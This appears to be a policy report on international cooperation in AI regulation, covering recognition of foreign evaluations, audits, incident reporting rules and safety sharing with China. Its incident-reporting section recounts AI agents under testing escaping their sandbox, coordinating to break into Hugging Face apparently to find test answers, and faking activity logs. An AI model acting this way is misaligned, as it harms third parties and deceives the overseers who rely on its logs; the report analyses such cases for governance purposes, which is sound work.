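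Article 39 belongs to the chapter on high-risk systems, so it doesn't cover evaluations of general-purpose models. Even some high-risk systems don't need a testing body, foreign or European. Providers of recruitment tools, for example, assess their own systems, so the Dutch hiring company from the earlier example wouldn't need one. The article matters most for AI in products that already need an outside assessment, such as many medical devices.

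Switzerland's experience shows how hard it can be to get the necessary agreement. Its mutual recognition agreement with the EU covers 20 product sectors and about two-thirds of their trade in industrial products. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Overview of artificial intelligence regulation* (2025) found that the AI Act affects 12 of those sectors, including machinery, lifts and toys, but that the agreement did not cover the Act's requirements. A Swiss company could therefore have a Swiss body assess a lift's ordinary safety, but still need both an assessment and a representative in the EU for the lift's AI.

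The double assessment is due to begin in August 2028. MedTech Europe's *EU–Switzerland relations* (2026) reports that the EU and Switzerland signed an updated agreement on 2 March 2026, but it still has to enter into force. In August 2026, Switzerland Global Enterprise's *Between a rock and a hard place* (2026) still warned exporters that the existing agreement does not automatically extend to the AI Act, and added that not every product with AI needs a European testing body. A manufacturer should check both points for its own product.

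Similar rules don't guarantee recognition either. The EU's new medical device rules took effect in May 2021, and Switzerland adopted matching ones. But the Swiss Federal Council's *Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA)* (2026) explains that the EU has since refused to update the agreement because negotiations about the wider relationship between the two sides stalled. Swiss device makers lost recognition even though their products and laboratories were no worse than before.

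### Illinois's yearly audits

Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that neither California nor New York requires this. The auditor must have access to people with expertise in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result.

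The Illinois General Assembly gave auditors a right to see all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted documents. The developer can require them to read it on its premises and take no notes or copies. The auditor's report must describe the method, any serious departures from the law and the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

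The audit provision doesn't require the auditor to be American, so a British firm could apply for the work. A regulator in Seoul could also read the published report. But the audit checks whether the developer has complied with the law's framework and disclosure duties. A company that followed its own weak safety plan could still get a clean report.

It isn't clear who will audit AI developers under the Illinois law. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, point out that the law names no licence, register or disciplinary board for auditors. They think accounting firms understand audits but will struggle to fit frontier expertise into their methods. Specialist AI laboratories, they think, have the expertise, but their work is testing models and they often have research ties to the developers. Malackowski and Malackowski co-founded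 an AI assurance company and would benefit from a new profession, but they describe the gap in the law accurately. The law forbids only financial interests, so they go too far in suggesting that it forbids research ties.

Illinois can designate a federal rule as a substitute for its own only if the federal rule requires independent audits at least as strict as the state's. A European assessment can't replace the Illinois audit, but the auditor could consider it as evidence.

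### Foreign evaluations of frontier models

None of these provisions obliges a regulator to accept another country's evaluation of a frontier model. The British and American institutes tested OpenAI's o1 together in 2024, so neither had to accept the other's evaluation. In September 2026, the White House asked for American officials to review new models before the British institute did, which suggests that the two countries were not close to formally accepting each other's evaluations.

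Informal reliance is harder to rule out, because a regulator that decides not to repeat a foreign test may never announce it. A developer can include a British evaluation in the Model Report it sends to the EU AI Office, and officials there can give the evaluation as much weight as they like.

### Common Criteria: broad membership, shallow recognition

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products such as firewalls and smart cards. Under the standard's recognition arrangement, a laboratory tests the product, a national scheme certifies it, and the other members recognise the certificate. Common Criteria's *News and Events* records 28 members in June 2017 and 36 in August 2025. Some members issue certificates (18 in March 2023), and the rest only accept them.

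Evaluators can check a product at seven assurance levels. A higher level means a more thorough check, not necessarily a more secure product. At the lowest levels evaluators mostly test the product and read its documents, while at the highest they examine mathematical models of its design. According to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, from Germany's IT security agency (BSI), CCRA members recognise checks only up to level 2, unless the certificate follows a "collaborative protection profile". This is a shared list of security requirements that an international group has drafted for one type of product.

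The original arrangement, from 2000, covered evaluations up to level 4. Members narrowed it in 2014 because they wanted results that other laboratories could compare and reproduce. The arrangement came to cover less thorough evaluations while its membership grew. This seems a fair trade, because thirty-six governments can agree that a laboratory followed a published list of tests but have less reason to trust each other's judgement of a secret chip design.

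Smaller groups can go further. Germany and France accept each other's certificates from short, fixed-time evaluations under ANSSI's *BSZ CSPN Mutual Recognition Agreement*. The two countries' cybersecurity agencies promise to keep discussing their methods and to maintain trust in each other's technical judgement.

Britain stopped issuing certificates in 2019. Its cyber security agency said that evaluating individual products mattered less and less to security overall, and that few British developers or customers wanted certification. Britain still accepts other members' certificates, but the arrangement depends on some members continuing to issue them.

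### One audit for five medical regulators

The Medical Device Single Audit Program is the closest precedent for Illinois's audits because it examines the company's management rather than approving individual products. One audit of a manufacturer covers the relevant requirements of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States, according to FDA's *Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP)*. The consultancy Emergo by UL reports in *Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP) Global QMS Progress* (2025) that the programme has operated since 2016 and that only Canada makes it compulsory.

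The five regulators put much of their effort into overseeing the auditing organisations. They jointly recognise each one, as a template letter from the FDA, the American medical regulator, shows. They reassess it every three or four years, with special assessments in between if needed, and can restrict or end its recognition. IMDRF (2021), a document from the international forum of device regulators, sets out how to grade an auditor's failings. An auditor must notify the regulators if it refuses, suspends or withdraws a manufacturer's certification, according to the FDA's *MDSAP AU P0029*.

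Each regulator still makes its own decision. Slides published by IMDRF (2026) show that the FDA reviews each report, assesses the risk and then decides what to do. The FDA can take a manufacturer off its routine inspection plan, which benefits the manufacturer and lets the FDA send its inspectors elsewhere.

The programme appears to work well enough to attract other countries. MedTech Europe's *Call to manufacturers* (2026) reports that Britain and South Korea have expressed interest in joining the council that runs it. But it still depends on the regulators' own staff. In February 2022 the programme stopped taking applications from new auditors because its members were busy with the pandemic (MDSAP, *Temporary Halt on Acceptance of Auditing Organization Applications*, 2022). A similar scheme for AI would need experts in every member government before it saved any of them work.

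### Aviation and the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators rely on each other's work more than regulators in almost any other field. Under an agreement between the United States and the EU, the authority in the manufacturer's country does most of the work of certifying a new aircraft. The other authority then validates the result, concentrating on new or unusual features.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, and the EU's aviation agency, EASA, accepted it soon afterwards. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a faulty reading from one sensor led software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

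China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash. The EU and many other countries followed while the FAA still said it saw no basis for a grounding. The FAA grounded it on 13 March, three days after the crash.

In October 2019, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities reported that the FAA had known too little about MCAS, the 737 MAX's flight-control software, to assess it independently. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees, and Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about the software. EASA had relied on the FAA, which had relied on Boeing, so the two agencies' approvals amounted to much less than two independent checks.

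EASA then refused to let the FAA approve Boeing's changes on its behalf. It reviewed the flight controls itself, flew its own tests and cleared the aircraft in January 2021, two months after the FAA. Canada added requirements, and China did not clear the aircraft until December 2021. The US–EU agreement remained in force, although EASA said it would examine American projects more closely.

Recognition did not prevent the crashes, but foreign authorities withdrew it within days. The withdrawal worked because they had the legal power to ground aircraft and enough engineers to judge the repair. A Korean AI regulator could suspend a British certificate just as quickly, but without its own testers it would have no good way of deciding when to restore it.

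### Does frontier AI meet the conditions?

| Condition | Where it mattered | Frontier AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed method and pass mark | Common Criteria's shared profiles | Voluntary guidance on automated tests, with no common pass mark |
| Regular checks on testers | The medical programme's joint assessments | The Network shares methods but doesn't accredit testers; Illinois names no register of auditors |
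| Independent and fully informed testers | Missing in the 737 MAX case | Developers control most access; Illinois auditors gain a legal right to documents in 2028 |
| Narrow scope | Level 2 in Common Criteria; management only in the medical programme | Easy to arrange |
| Right to check and refuse | The groundings in 2019; the FDA's review of each report | Governments still have it |
| Steady political relations | Missing for Swiss medical devices | Doubtful, after the dispute over British access |
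| A product that stays the same | Fixed versions of firewalls and aircraft | Models, tools and filters change often |

On this evidence, regulators could start accepting each other's test reports now, if the reports come with logs and the results are comparable. Before accepting each other's testing bodies, they would need a way to assess them, and governments could copy the medical programme's design for this. General safety certificates are a long way off because there is no common pass mark. A narrow certificate might come sooner, such as one confirming that a laboratory ran a named test on a named model with stated settings.

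### How long can a certificate last?

Common Criteria certificates stay on the main list for five years. Some members choose shorter periods. The United States, for example, issued a certificate for Juniper's network software in June 2026 that expires after two years, according to *Common Criteria*, sec-certs' database of certificates. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allows certificates for high-risk systems to last up to four or five years, depending on the type of system. These periods are much too long for a frontier model that its developer updates every month.

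Suppose each monthly update independently has a 5% chance of changing the model enough to overturn the test result. The chance that the result still holds after *n* updates is 0.95ⁿ, which is 54% after a year, 29% after two years and 5% after five. A regulator that wanted at least a 90% chance could rely on the result for only two months. The 5% figure is invented, but even at 1% the chance would fall to 55% after five years.

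A certificate can also go out of date when the model stays the same. Someone may find a better way to elicit dangerous knowledge, connect the model to new tools or publish an attack that defeats its filter. So a certificate should name the exact version, safeguards and settings, and it should lapse after a fixed period even if the developer changes nothing. Common Criteria schemes face a milder form of this problem. For example, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Common Criteria* page carries a July 2026 bulletin about a vulnerability in particular versions of Cisco's router software.

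Retesting everything after each update is impractical. If a full biology test takes six weeks and the model changes every four, the certificate will always describe an older model. Developers could offer a frozen version for uses that need a certificate, as some already do for business customers who want predictable behaviour, but a frozen model may miss safety improvements.

A better arrangement would separate audits of the company from tests of the model. An auditor could check once a year that the developer tests every update properly and stops a release when it should. The developer would run a short set of tests after each update, and an outside tester would repeat the full set every few months, or sooner if the short test results changed by more than an agreed amount. Foreign regulators could accept each audit for a year, but each test result only for the version of the model tested.

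### Shopping for a lenient tester

Critics of mutual recognition object that developers will go to the most lenient tester. If ten countries accept each other's certificates, the most lenient one sets the standard for all ten. In 2012 reporters from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* posed as the makers of a dangerously flawed hip implant and found European testing bodies that seemed willing to approve it. Approval by one body would have allowed the implant to be sold throughout the EU.

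The objection holds even if every tester is equally strict. Suppose ten laboratories each have a 5% chance of wrongly passing a dangerous model, and their errors are independent. A developer that can try them one after another without disclosing failures has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of getting the model certified. The remedy is to make developers register every test before it starts and to report every refusal to all the regulators, much as the medical programme reports refused certifications.

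Recognition arrangements usually set minimum criteria for testers. These exclude incompetent testers, but a tester can meet every criterion and still decide each doubtful case in the developer's favour. Members can also review one another's work, as they do under Common Criteria. Peer review is better at finding lenient judgements because reviewers see real cases, although they may go easy on colleagues who will later review them.

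How auditors are chosen and paid also matters. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. In an experiment, economists assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. The auditors' reports became more accurate, and the factories polluted less.

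Illinois bans audit fees that depend on the result, but the developer still chooses its auditor and can choose a different one next year. A government institute doesn't need these fees, but it may need the developer's goodwill to see the next model early, as the British institute does.

The strongest protection is the receiving regulator's right to test a model again. Re-testing every model would remove the savings from recognition, so the regulator should re-test a few certified models chosen at random, plus any whose certificates look suspicious. The recognition agreement needs to guarantee access to the version that was originally tested, since a developer whose certificate is in doubt has little reason to provide it voluntarily.

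## Reporting one incident to several regulators

A model can cause harm during testing or even after passing every test. Its developer may then have to report the same incident to several regulators, each with its own deadline, form and definition of an incident.

### What counts as an incident

California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", which their laws define identically, as Arnold and Llerena point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026). There are four kinds:

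- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk, as the laws define it, turns into actual harm
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

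Only deception is reportable before any harm occurs. If a foreign government stole a model's weights, the developer might have nothing to report until somebody was hurt.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents". These are events that directly or indirectly lead to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) explains that legislators wrote this definition for AI systems and never adapted it to models. "Property" seems to mean physical objects, so a purely digital break-in might not count. The European Commission's guidelines and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice do include serious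 cybersecurity breaches, but neither document is binding.

| Regime | Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" |
| EU Code of Practice | Developers that signed it | The same | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
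| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | The Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, California and New York require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

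The deadlines also start at different moments. California's starts when the developer discovers the incident, and the European code's starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. Under New York State Senate's *A. 9449*, the bill containing the RAISE Act's text, the 72 hours start when the developer either concludes that an incident has occurred or knows enough to reasonably believe that one has, so a company can't gain time by delaying its conclusion. New York's penalties for failing to report apply only to large developers, although smaller ones have the same duty to report.

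China has much shorter deadlines, but they come from general cybersecurity rules. Since November 2025, most network operators have had four hours to report a sufficiently serious incident, and operators of critical infrastructure have had one hour. South Korea's AI Basic Act requires the largest developers to monitor and respond to safety incidents and to send the minister their risk management results. These duties do not include reporting each incident by a deadline.

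### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. They seem to have been looking for the test's answers. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 agents found a message board where they could communicate, and 700 joined the attack. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to the test.

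OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were involved, so it must have known by then. The deadlines below count from that date, which makes them the latest possible.

| Date | Event or deadline |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | The EU's duties for general-purpose models begin |
| 1 January 2026 | California's SB 53 takes effect |
| 9 July 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol while the incident is already under way |
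| 11 July | Date of the incident in the public AI Incident Database |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the breach |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| 24 July | New York's 72 hours would have ended, had its law been in force |
| 26 July | The European code's five days for a cybersecurity breach end |
| 2 August | The AI Office gains powers to enforce the duties |
| 5 August | California's 15 days end, if the incident was reportable |
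| 1 January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act takes effect |

**European Union.** The duty to report was in force, although the AI Office could not yet enforce it. Bastians and Herbosch conclude that the incident was reportable, and OpenAI did disclose it to the AI Office. Their argument depends partly on GPT-5.6 Sol's involvement. The Act essentially covers models on the EU market, so an incident involving only the unreleased model might not have been reportable. But because Sol was also involved, the Act applied, and a proper report had to cover both models. The duty applied even though the incident happened during a test, because the code's reporting commitment covers a model's whole life, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes.

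An initial report under the code must give the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved and the evidence of its involvement. It must also describe the developer's response and recommend what the authorities should do. The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

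California's SB 53 was in force, but a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. Nobody had been killed or injured, and the damage was far below a billion dollars, so only the deception category could apply. KQED reports that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, which fits its wording better. They point out that the test was designed to elicit hacking in a controlled environment, not deception or an attack on a real company.

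In July, Arnold and Llerena could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation that found agents had faked parts of their activity logs. This finding, which came out after the state official gave his view, makes deception much easier to show. The remaining obstacle is showing "materially increased catastrophic risk", which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest condition to meet. It is also unclear whether the unreleased model used enough training compute to count as a frontier model.

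A cautious developer would have reported the incident anyway, because California requires very little information. The form in SB 53, reproduced by the legal database CounselStack, has four items: the incident's date, why it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model.

New York's RAISE Act was not yet in force. The same incident in 2027 would raise the same doubts, because the definition and the four items match California's, but the developer would have three days instead of 15 to resolve those doubts.

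Not every incident has been formally reported under the European rules either. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a software package registry, with hundreds of uploads. The Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. A regulator can still ask questions, but only if it learns of an incident some other way, as the AI Office had. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

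### Should more incidents be reportable?

The governor's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) started a review of California's law, and LawAI, a legal research institute, has proposed amendments. These would require frontier developers to report certain events even if no one is harmed, including theft of unreleased weights, an autonomous cyberattack, and a model getting around its developer's controls. The duty would cover all of a developer's general-purpose models, however much compute went into them. Developers would also have to report near misses that they considered important for public safety.

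Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, now also wants it strengthened to require monitoring of models during training and testing. One expert he interviewed suspects that the cost of monitoring would also hold back OpenAI's smaller competitors.

The Office of Emergency Services defends a narrow reporting duty, telling Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* warns that existing reports could become a formality if nobody analyses them. That concern supports hiring analysts, but it is a weak reason to exclude an event like the Hugging Face break-in. LawAI's list is better than the current definition because a developer can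 observe whether its model attacked another company, but can only guess whether the attack increased catastrophic risk.

### One record for several forms

The OECD's common reporting framework for AI incidents, published in 2025, offers a voluntary shared structure for these reports. Its 29 fields include the incident's title, date and description, the type and severity of harm, the people affected, the industry, and details of the data, the model and its task. Only a few fields are mandatory, so a small organisation can file a basic report and a frontier developer can add detail.

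The OECD separates incidents, which have caused harm, from hazards, which could plausibly cause it. Its scheme therefore covers near misses, which most laws do not. The definitions also differ in wording. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* points out that the Act defines a serious incident as an "incident", while the OECD uses "event", a word that some EU laws reserve for something that might lead to an incident.

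A developer could keep one record based on the OECD's fields and add whatever each law requires.

| In the developer's record | OECD framework | EU Code of Practice | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it happened | Date | Start and end dates | Date |
| What happened | Title and description | Chain of events | Short, plain statement |
| Harm | Type, severity and people affected | Harm and victims | Only where it explains why the incident qualifies |
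| Model | Details of the model and its task | Model and evidence of its involvement | Whether the incident involved internal use |
| Legal grounds | None | Type of serious incident, which sets the deadline | Reasons the incident qualifies |

For the Hugging Face incident, the developer would need to write the first four rows only once, and its lawyers would write the legal grounds separately for each regulator. The record should mark which facts are confirmed, because the shortest deadline will usually pass before the investigation ends. Both American laws let developers amend a report later.

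The European Commission has moved towards this structure. *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* says that the Commission seeks to align its approach to high-risk AI systems with the OECD's framework. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance* notes that the guidance does not cover general-purpose models, but suggests that companies with reporting duties for both align their processes. Some companies must also report under EU rules on privacy, cybersecurity or financial services. The consultancy RSM therefore recommends collecting the evidence once and using it for every regulator.

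### When a federal report is enough

SB 53 offers another way to avoid duplicate reports. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's. The federal document must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, but it does not have to require reports to California.

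A developer that wants to use this route declares its intention to the office. From then on, following the federal rules counts as complying with the state's reporting duty, and breaking them counts as a violation of state law. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal rules stop being equivalent. New York has nearly the same provision, except that the developer must send the state a copy of each report when it sends the original to federal authorities. California could therefore miss incidents that are reported to New York.

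The federal task force's reporting demand of September 2026 might qualify as a guidance document, but it would have to match California's requirements, and the state would have to designate it. The FRONTIER bill in Congress looks like a stronger candidate. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, it has a 72-hour deadline, and three of its four triggers don't require any harm to have occurred. An earlier bill allowed 15 days, which would have matched California's deadline but probably failed New York's test.

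Neither state can designate foreign rules, so a report to the AI Office could contain far more than the four items California requires and still not satisfy SB 53.

### Why regulators don't pool reports

If regulators combined their reports, one country could learn from another's incident before the same failure happened at home. Confidentiality rules make this difficult. California can pass reports to the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but SB 53 doesn't mention foreign regulators or other developers. New York can share reports with "other governmental entities", which might include foreign ones. The AI Act allows the EU to exchange confidential information with regulators abroad, but only under a confidentiality agreement. The public will get anonymised yearly summaries, from 2027 in California and 2028 in New York.

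Developers also worry about liability. California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face hack and other incidents. The state alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to provide details (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). Other developers may conclude that they should admit less. But the state also alleges deception and recklessness, and a rule that protected companies from such claims whenever they filed a report would be far too generous.

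A detailed report may also create a security risk by explaining how to repeat an attack. Regulators should not just add up their incident counts, because an incident that is not reportable in California may be "serious" in Europe. They should exchange the underlying facts, such as the number of people hurt and the cost of the damage, so that each can apply its own severity scale.

Aviation offers a partial answer to the liability problem. In the United States, pilots can report safety problems to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator generally doesn't fine or suspend a pilot who broke a rule unintentionally and reported it within ten days. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. Bastians and Herbosch suggest a milder version for AI, in which the AI Office would treat developers that report all their incidents as acting in good faith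 and would focus on monitoring rather than punishing them.

NASA's scheme would be hard to copy exactly. A pilot can stay anonymous among many thousands, but only a handful of companies build frontier models, so readers could often guess which one had filed a report. The scheme's more useful feature is that NASA collects the reports but has no power to punish anyone. National AI institutes without enforcement powers could likewise collect reports of near misses, while regulators continued to receive the compulsory reports.

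Cybersecurity provides a model for sharing technical details. According to a bill from the California Legislature, a 2015 US law exempted information about cyber threats from freedom of information requests and barred regulators from using it for enforcement. The protection lapsed for about six weeks in late 2025 because Congress had not renewed it, so a permanent law would be safer. Security teams also label each warning to show how widely the recipient may share it. With similar labels, the AI Office could quickly warn other developers about a weakness, give foreign institutes the technical details and keep the company's trade secrets to itself.

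## Deciding which safety work to share with a rival state

Governments that hesitate to share incident reports with their allies will be much more hesitant to share them with a rival, meaning a state that might use what it learns against them. The United States and China each suspect the other would do this. China isn't a member of the Network, so its researchers learn about the members' methods mostly from what the members publish.

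### Four risks, four kinds of work

Bucknall and colleagues describe four ways in which cooperating with a rival on AI safety could backfire:

- The work could make AI more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways.
- It could help the rival catch up.
- It could expose secrets about other sensitive technology, such as the weak points of a country's digital infrastructure.
- It could give the rival a chance to do damage, for example by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in jointly written software.

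They assess these risks in four areas: verification, protocols, infrastructure and evaluations.

Verification means checking claims about an AI system or the computers behind it. Suppose the United States and China agreed to declare every training run above 10²⁶ operations and wanted a device that checks the count. Counting operations doesn't improve a model. But inspectors who visit a data centre to check the device could learn what chips and security systems it has, and a rival that helped design the device could build in a way to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying people to find flaws. Their model for limiting what inspectors learn is the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries fly over each other's territory using only certified sensors with a fixed resolution. (The United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia in 2021.)

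Protocols are agreed procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident. Writing one mostly means recording what both sides already know. The main danger is political, since governments and companies often use standards bodies to advance their own interests. For instance, one government might want the definition of an incident to include political speech.

Infrastructure includes shared computers and software. A joint computing cluster for safety research could train a hacking model just as well as it could run safety experiments. Either partner could also tamper with the cluster, though each would have a good chance of noticing what the other was doing. Testing software such as Inspect carries much less risk, and anyone can already download it.

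Sharing an evaluation can be risky even though evaluations measure a model without improving it. The hypothetical British biology test would come with elicitation methods, which can improve a model directly. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its performance on many tasks, and some developers now build the instruction into their products. The test would also help a state that wanted a dangerous model to measure its progress. An evaluation's subject may also be secret. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* explains that the company worked with the US nuclear security agency because information about nuclear weapons is so sensitive that a private company can't easily handle such evaluations alone. The agency is very unlikely to share its questions with China.

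| Example | More capable AI everywhere? | Help for the rival? | Secrets exposed? | Chance to do damage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device that checks training compute | Unlikely | Unlikely | Details of the data centre | A hidden way to cheat |
| Common definition of an incident | No | No | Very few | Bending the definition to suit one side |
| Joint computing cluster | Possibly | Possibly, but hard to hide | Details of national infrastructure | Misuse and tampering |
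| Biology test | Only indirectly | Elicitation methods and a measure of progress | Hazardous knowledge | Access to models during joint tests |

Bucknall and colleagues judge verification and protocols less difficult because the two sides can mostly confirm or write down things they already know. Infrastructure and evaluations are more likely to give the rival a tool or some knowledge it lacked. The researchers don't advise against cooperating on infrastructure or evaluations, and they set out to compare risks, not benefits.

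The four areas are too broad to settle a particular case. A test for biased answers belongs to a "difficult" area, but sharing it would reveal far less than an inspection of a military data centre, which belongs to an "easy" one. A government should therefore assess each item separately against the four risks.

### Why share widely?

The best argument for sharing is self-interest. An epidemic that began with help from a Chinese model would not stay in China. Chinese developers publish the weights of many strong models, which people download worldwide, so the quality of Chinese safeguards matters to Americans. If an American laboratory finds a better way to remove knowledge of pathogens from a model before release, Americans are safer if its Chinese competitors use it too.

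Accidents can also look like attacks. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI took days to connect the break-in with its own agents. If those agents had got into a Chinese hospital's network, the Chinese government might have spent those days planning retaliation. A shared way to identify and report runaway agents would make that mistake less likely.

China's record in other industries suggests that it would take safety methods seriously, though sceptics sometimes assume it would ignore them or use them only for show. In a profile by Schmidt Sciences, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding calls China's safety record in civil aviation and nuclear power "remarkable". American regulators and manufacturers helped China modernise its aviation safety after a run of crashes in the 1990s. This benefited American passengers and Boeing, which wanted to sell aircraft in China.

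### Why hold back?

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) compares safety technology to seatbelts and brakes, which could encourage a driver to go faster. A military that doesn't trust an AI system will keep it away from important decisions. If a foreign safety method makes the system more reliable, the military may start using the system for those decisions.

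Sharing a safety method could increase the total risk if it leads the rival to use the system more. Suppose a rival uses a system 1,000 times a year, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious accident each time, for an average of 0.1 accidents a year. A shared method halves the chance of an accident, but the rival now trusts the system enough to use it 3,000 times a year. The average rises to 0.15. The method would have reduced accidents only if use had less than doubled.

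The argument that safety methods increase the use of AI is sound, but nobody has measured by how much. Armed forces may adopt AI quickly whether or not it is reliable, because they fear that the other side will. In that case, sharing safety methods would make their AI safer without much increasing its use.

Safety work can also improve the rival's models, as reinforcement learning from human feedback does. RAND adds that some of the knowledge could help developers make systems more efficient without making them safer, which would be especially valuable to Chinese companies that can't buy the best chips. Sharing can also reveal weaknesses, since a list of the attacks a filter blocks gives an attacker a good starting point for finding ones it misses.

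Sharing a safety test can create false assurance, a risk that gets too little attention. A rival could train its models to pass the test, and the country that supplied it might then worry less about them. Even without cheating, a model that refuses dangerous requests in English might answer them in Mandarin. A government that shares a test should not treat the rival's score as proof of safety unless it can run the test itself.

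### What nuclear rivals shared

Both sides of this debate appeal to nuclear history. In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), Ding examined American decisions about sharing nuclear safety and security technology with the Soviet Union, Russia, China and Pakistan. He argues that the technology's complexity matters as well as politics. A simple device can be explained in a speech or a short document, but sharing a complex one takes tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that experts pass on by working together, and this requires them to trust each other.

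| Recipient | What the United States shared | What it withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, early 1960s | The basic idea of permissive action links (coded locks) | Details of its weapons |
| Russia, 1990s | Equipment and training for moving and storing warheads and nuclear material | Details of its weapons |
| China, 1990s | Methods of guarding and accounting for nuclear material | Permissive action links |
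| Pakistan, after 2001 | Training and security equipment | Permissive action links |

An American defence official publicly described the early locks on nuclear weapons in 1962. Later versions were built deep into the warhead, so explaining them could reveal how the warhead worked. This was one reason the United States refused to share them with China in the 1990s. Scientists from the two countries' weapons laboratories worked together on protecting nuclear material, but the programme collapsed at the end of the decade amid accusations that China had stolen American warhead designs. American and Russian laboratory scientists, by contrast, built enough trust to work together for years, at first with strong support from both governments.

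Pakistan is the best precedent for the seatbelt argument. According to RAND, American policymakers feared that better locks would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at a higher state of readiness, which could increase overall risk. Pakistan also had reason to be wary, as any recipient of a safety tool might, because an American lock could have contained a hidden way to disable the weapon.

This history supports sharing simple ideas even with an enemy. It gives less support to sharing complex methods, because these need close contact between experts, which often ends first when relations worsen. AI elicitation is closer to a complex method. When three friendly institutes got different scores on school maths problems in 2024, they had to exchange code and read transcripts together to find out why. American and Chinese testers would have trouble getting permission to do the same.

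The comparison with nuclear weapon locks has limits. Unlike a permissive action link, which doesn't make a bomb more powerful, some AI safety methods make models more capable. Engineers can also check that a lock works much more easily than they can establish that a model will refuse every dangerous request. Governments owned the nuclear technology, but private companies own most frontier models, and researchers have already published many safety methods.

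### China's own safety frameworks

China has several documents that a foreign regulator might want to compare with its own. The broadest is the AI Safety Governance Framework from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, which published version 2.0 in September 2025. This nonbinding guidance covers faults in the technology, misuse and wider effects on society. The risks it covers include AI that helps with nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and AI that escapes human control.

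The closest match to a Western company's safety framework comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing. Their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework of July 2025 sets "red lines" that a model must not cross and "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings. Bucknall and colleagues note that in 2024 seventeen companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments organised by a think tank under China's industry ministry.

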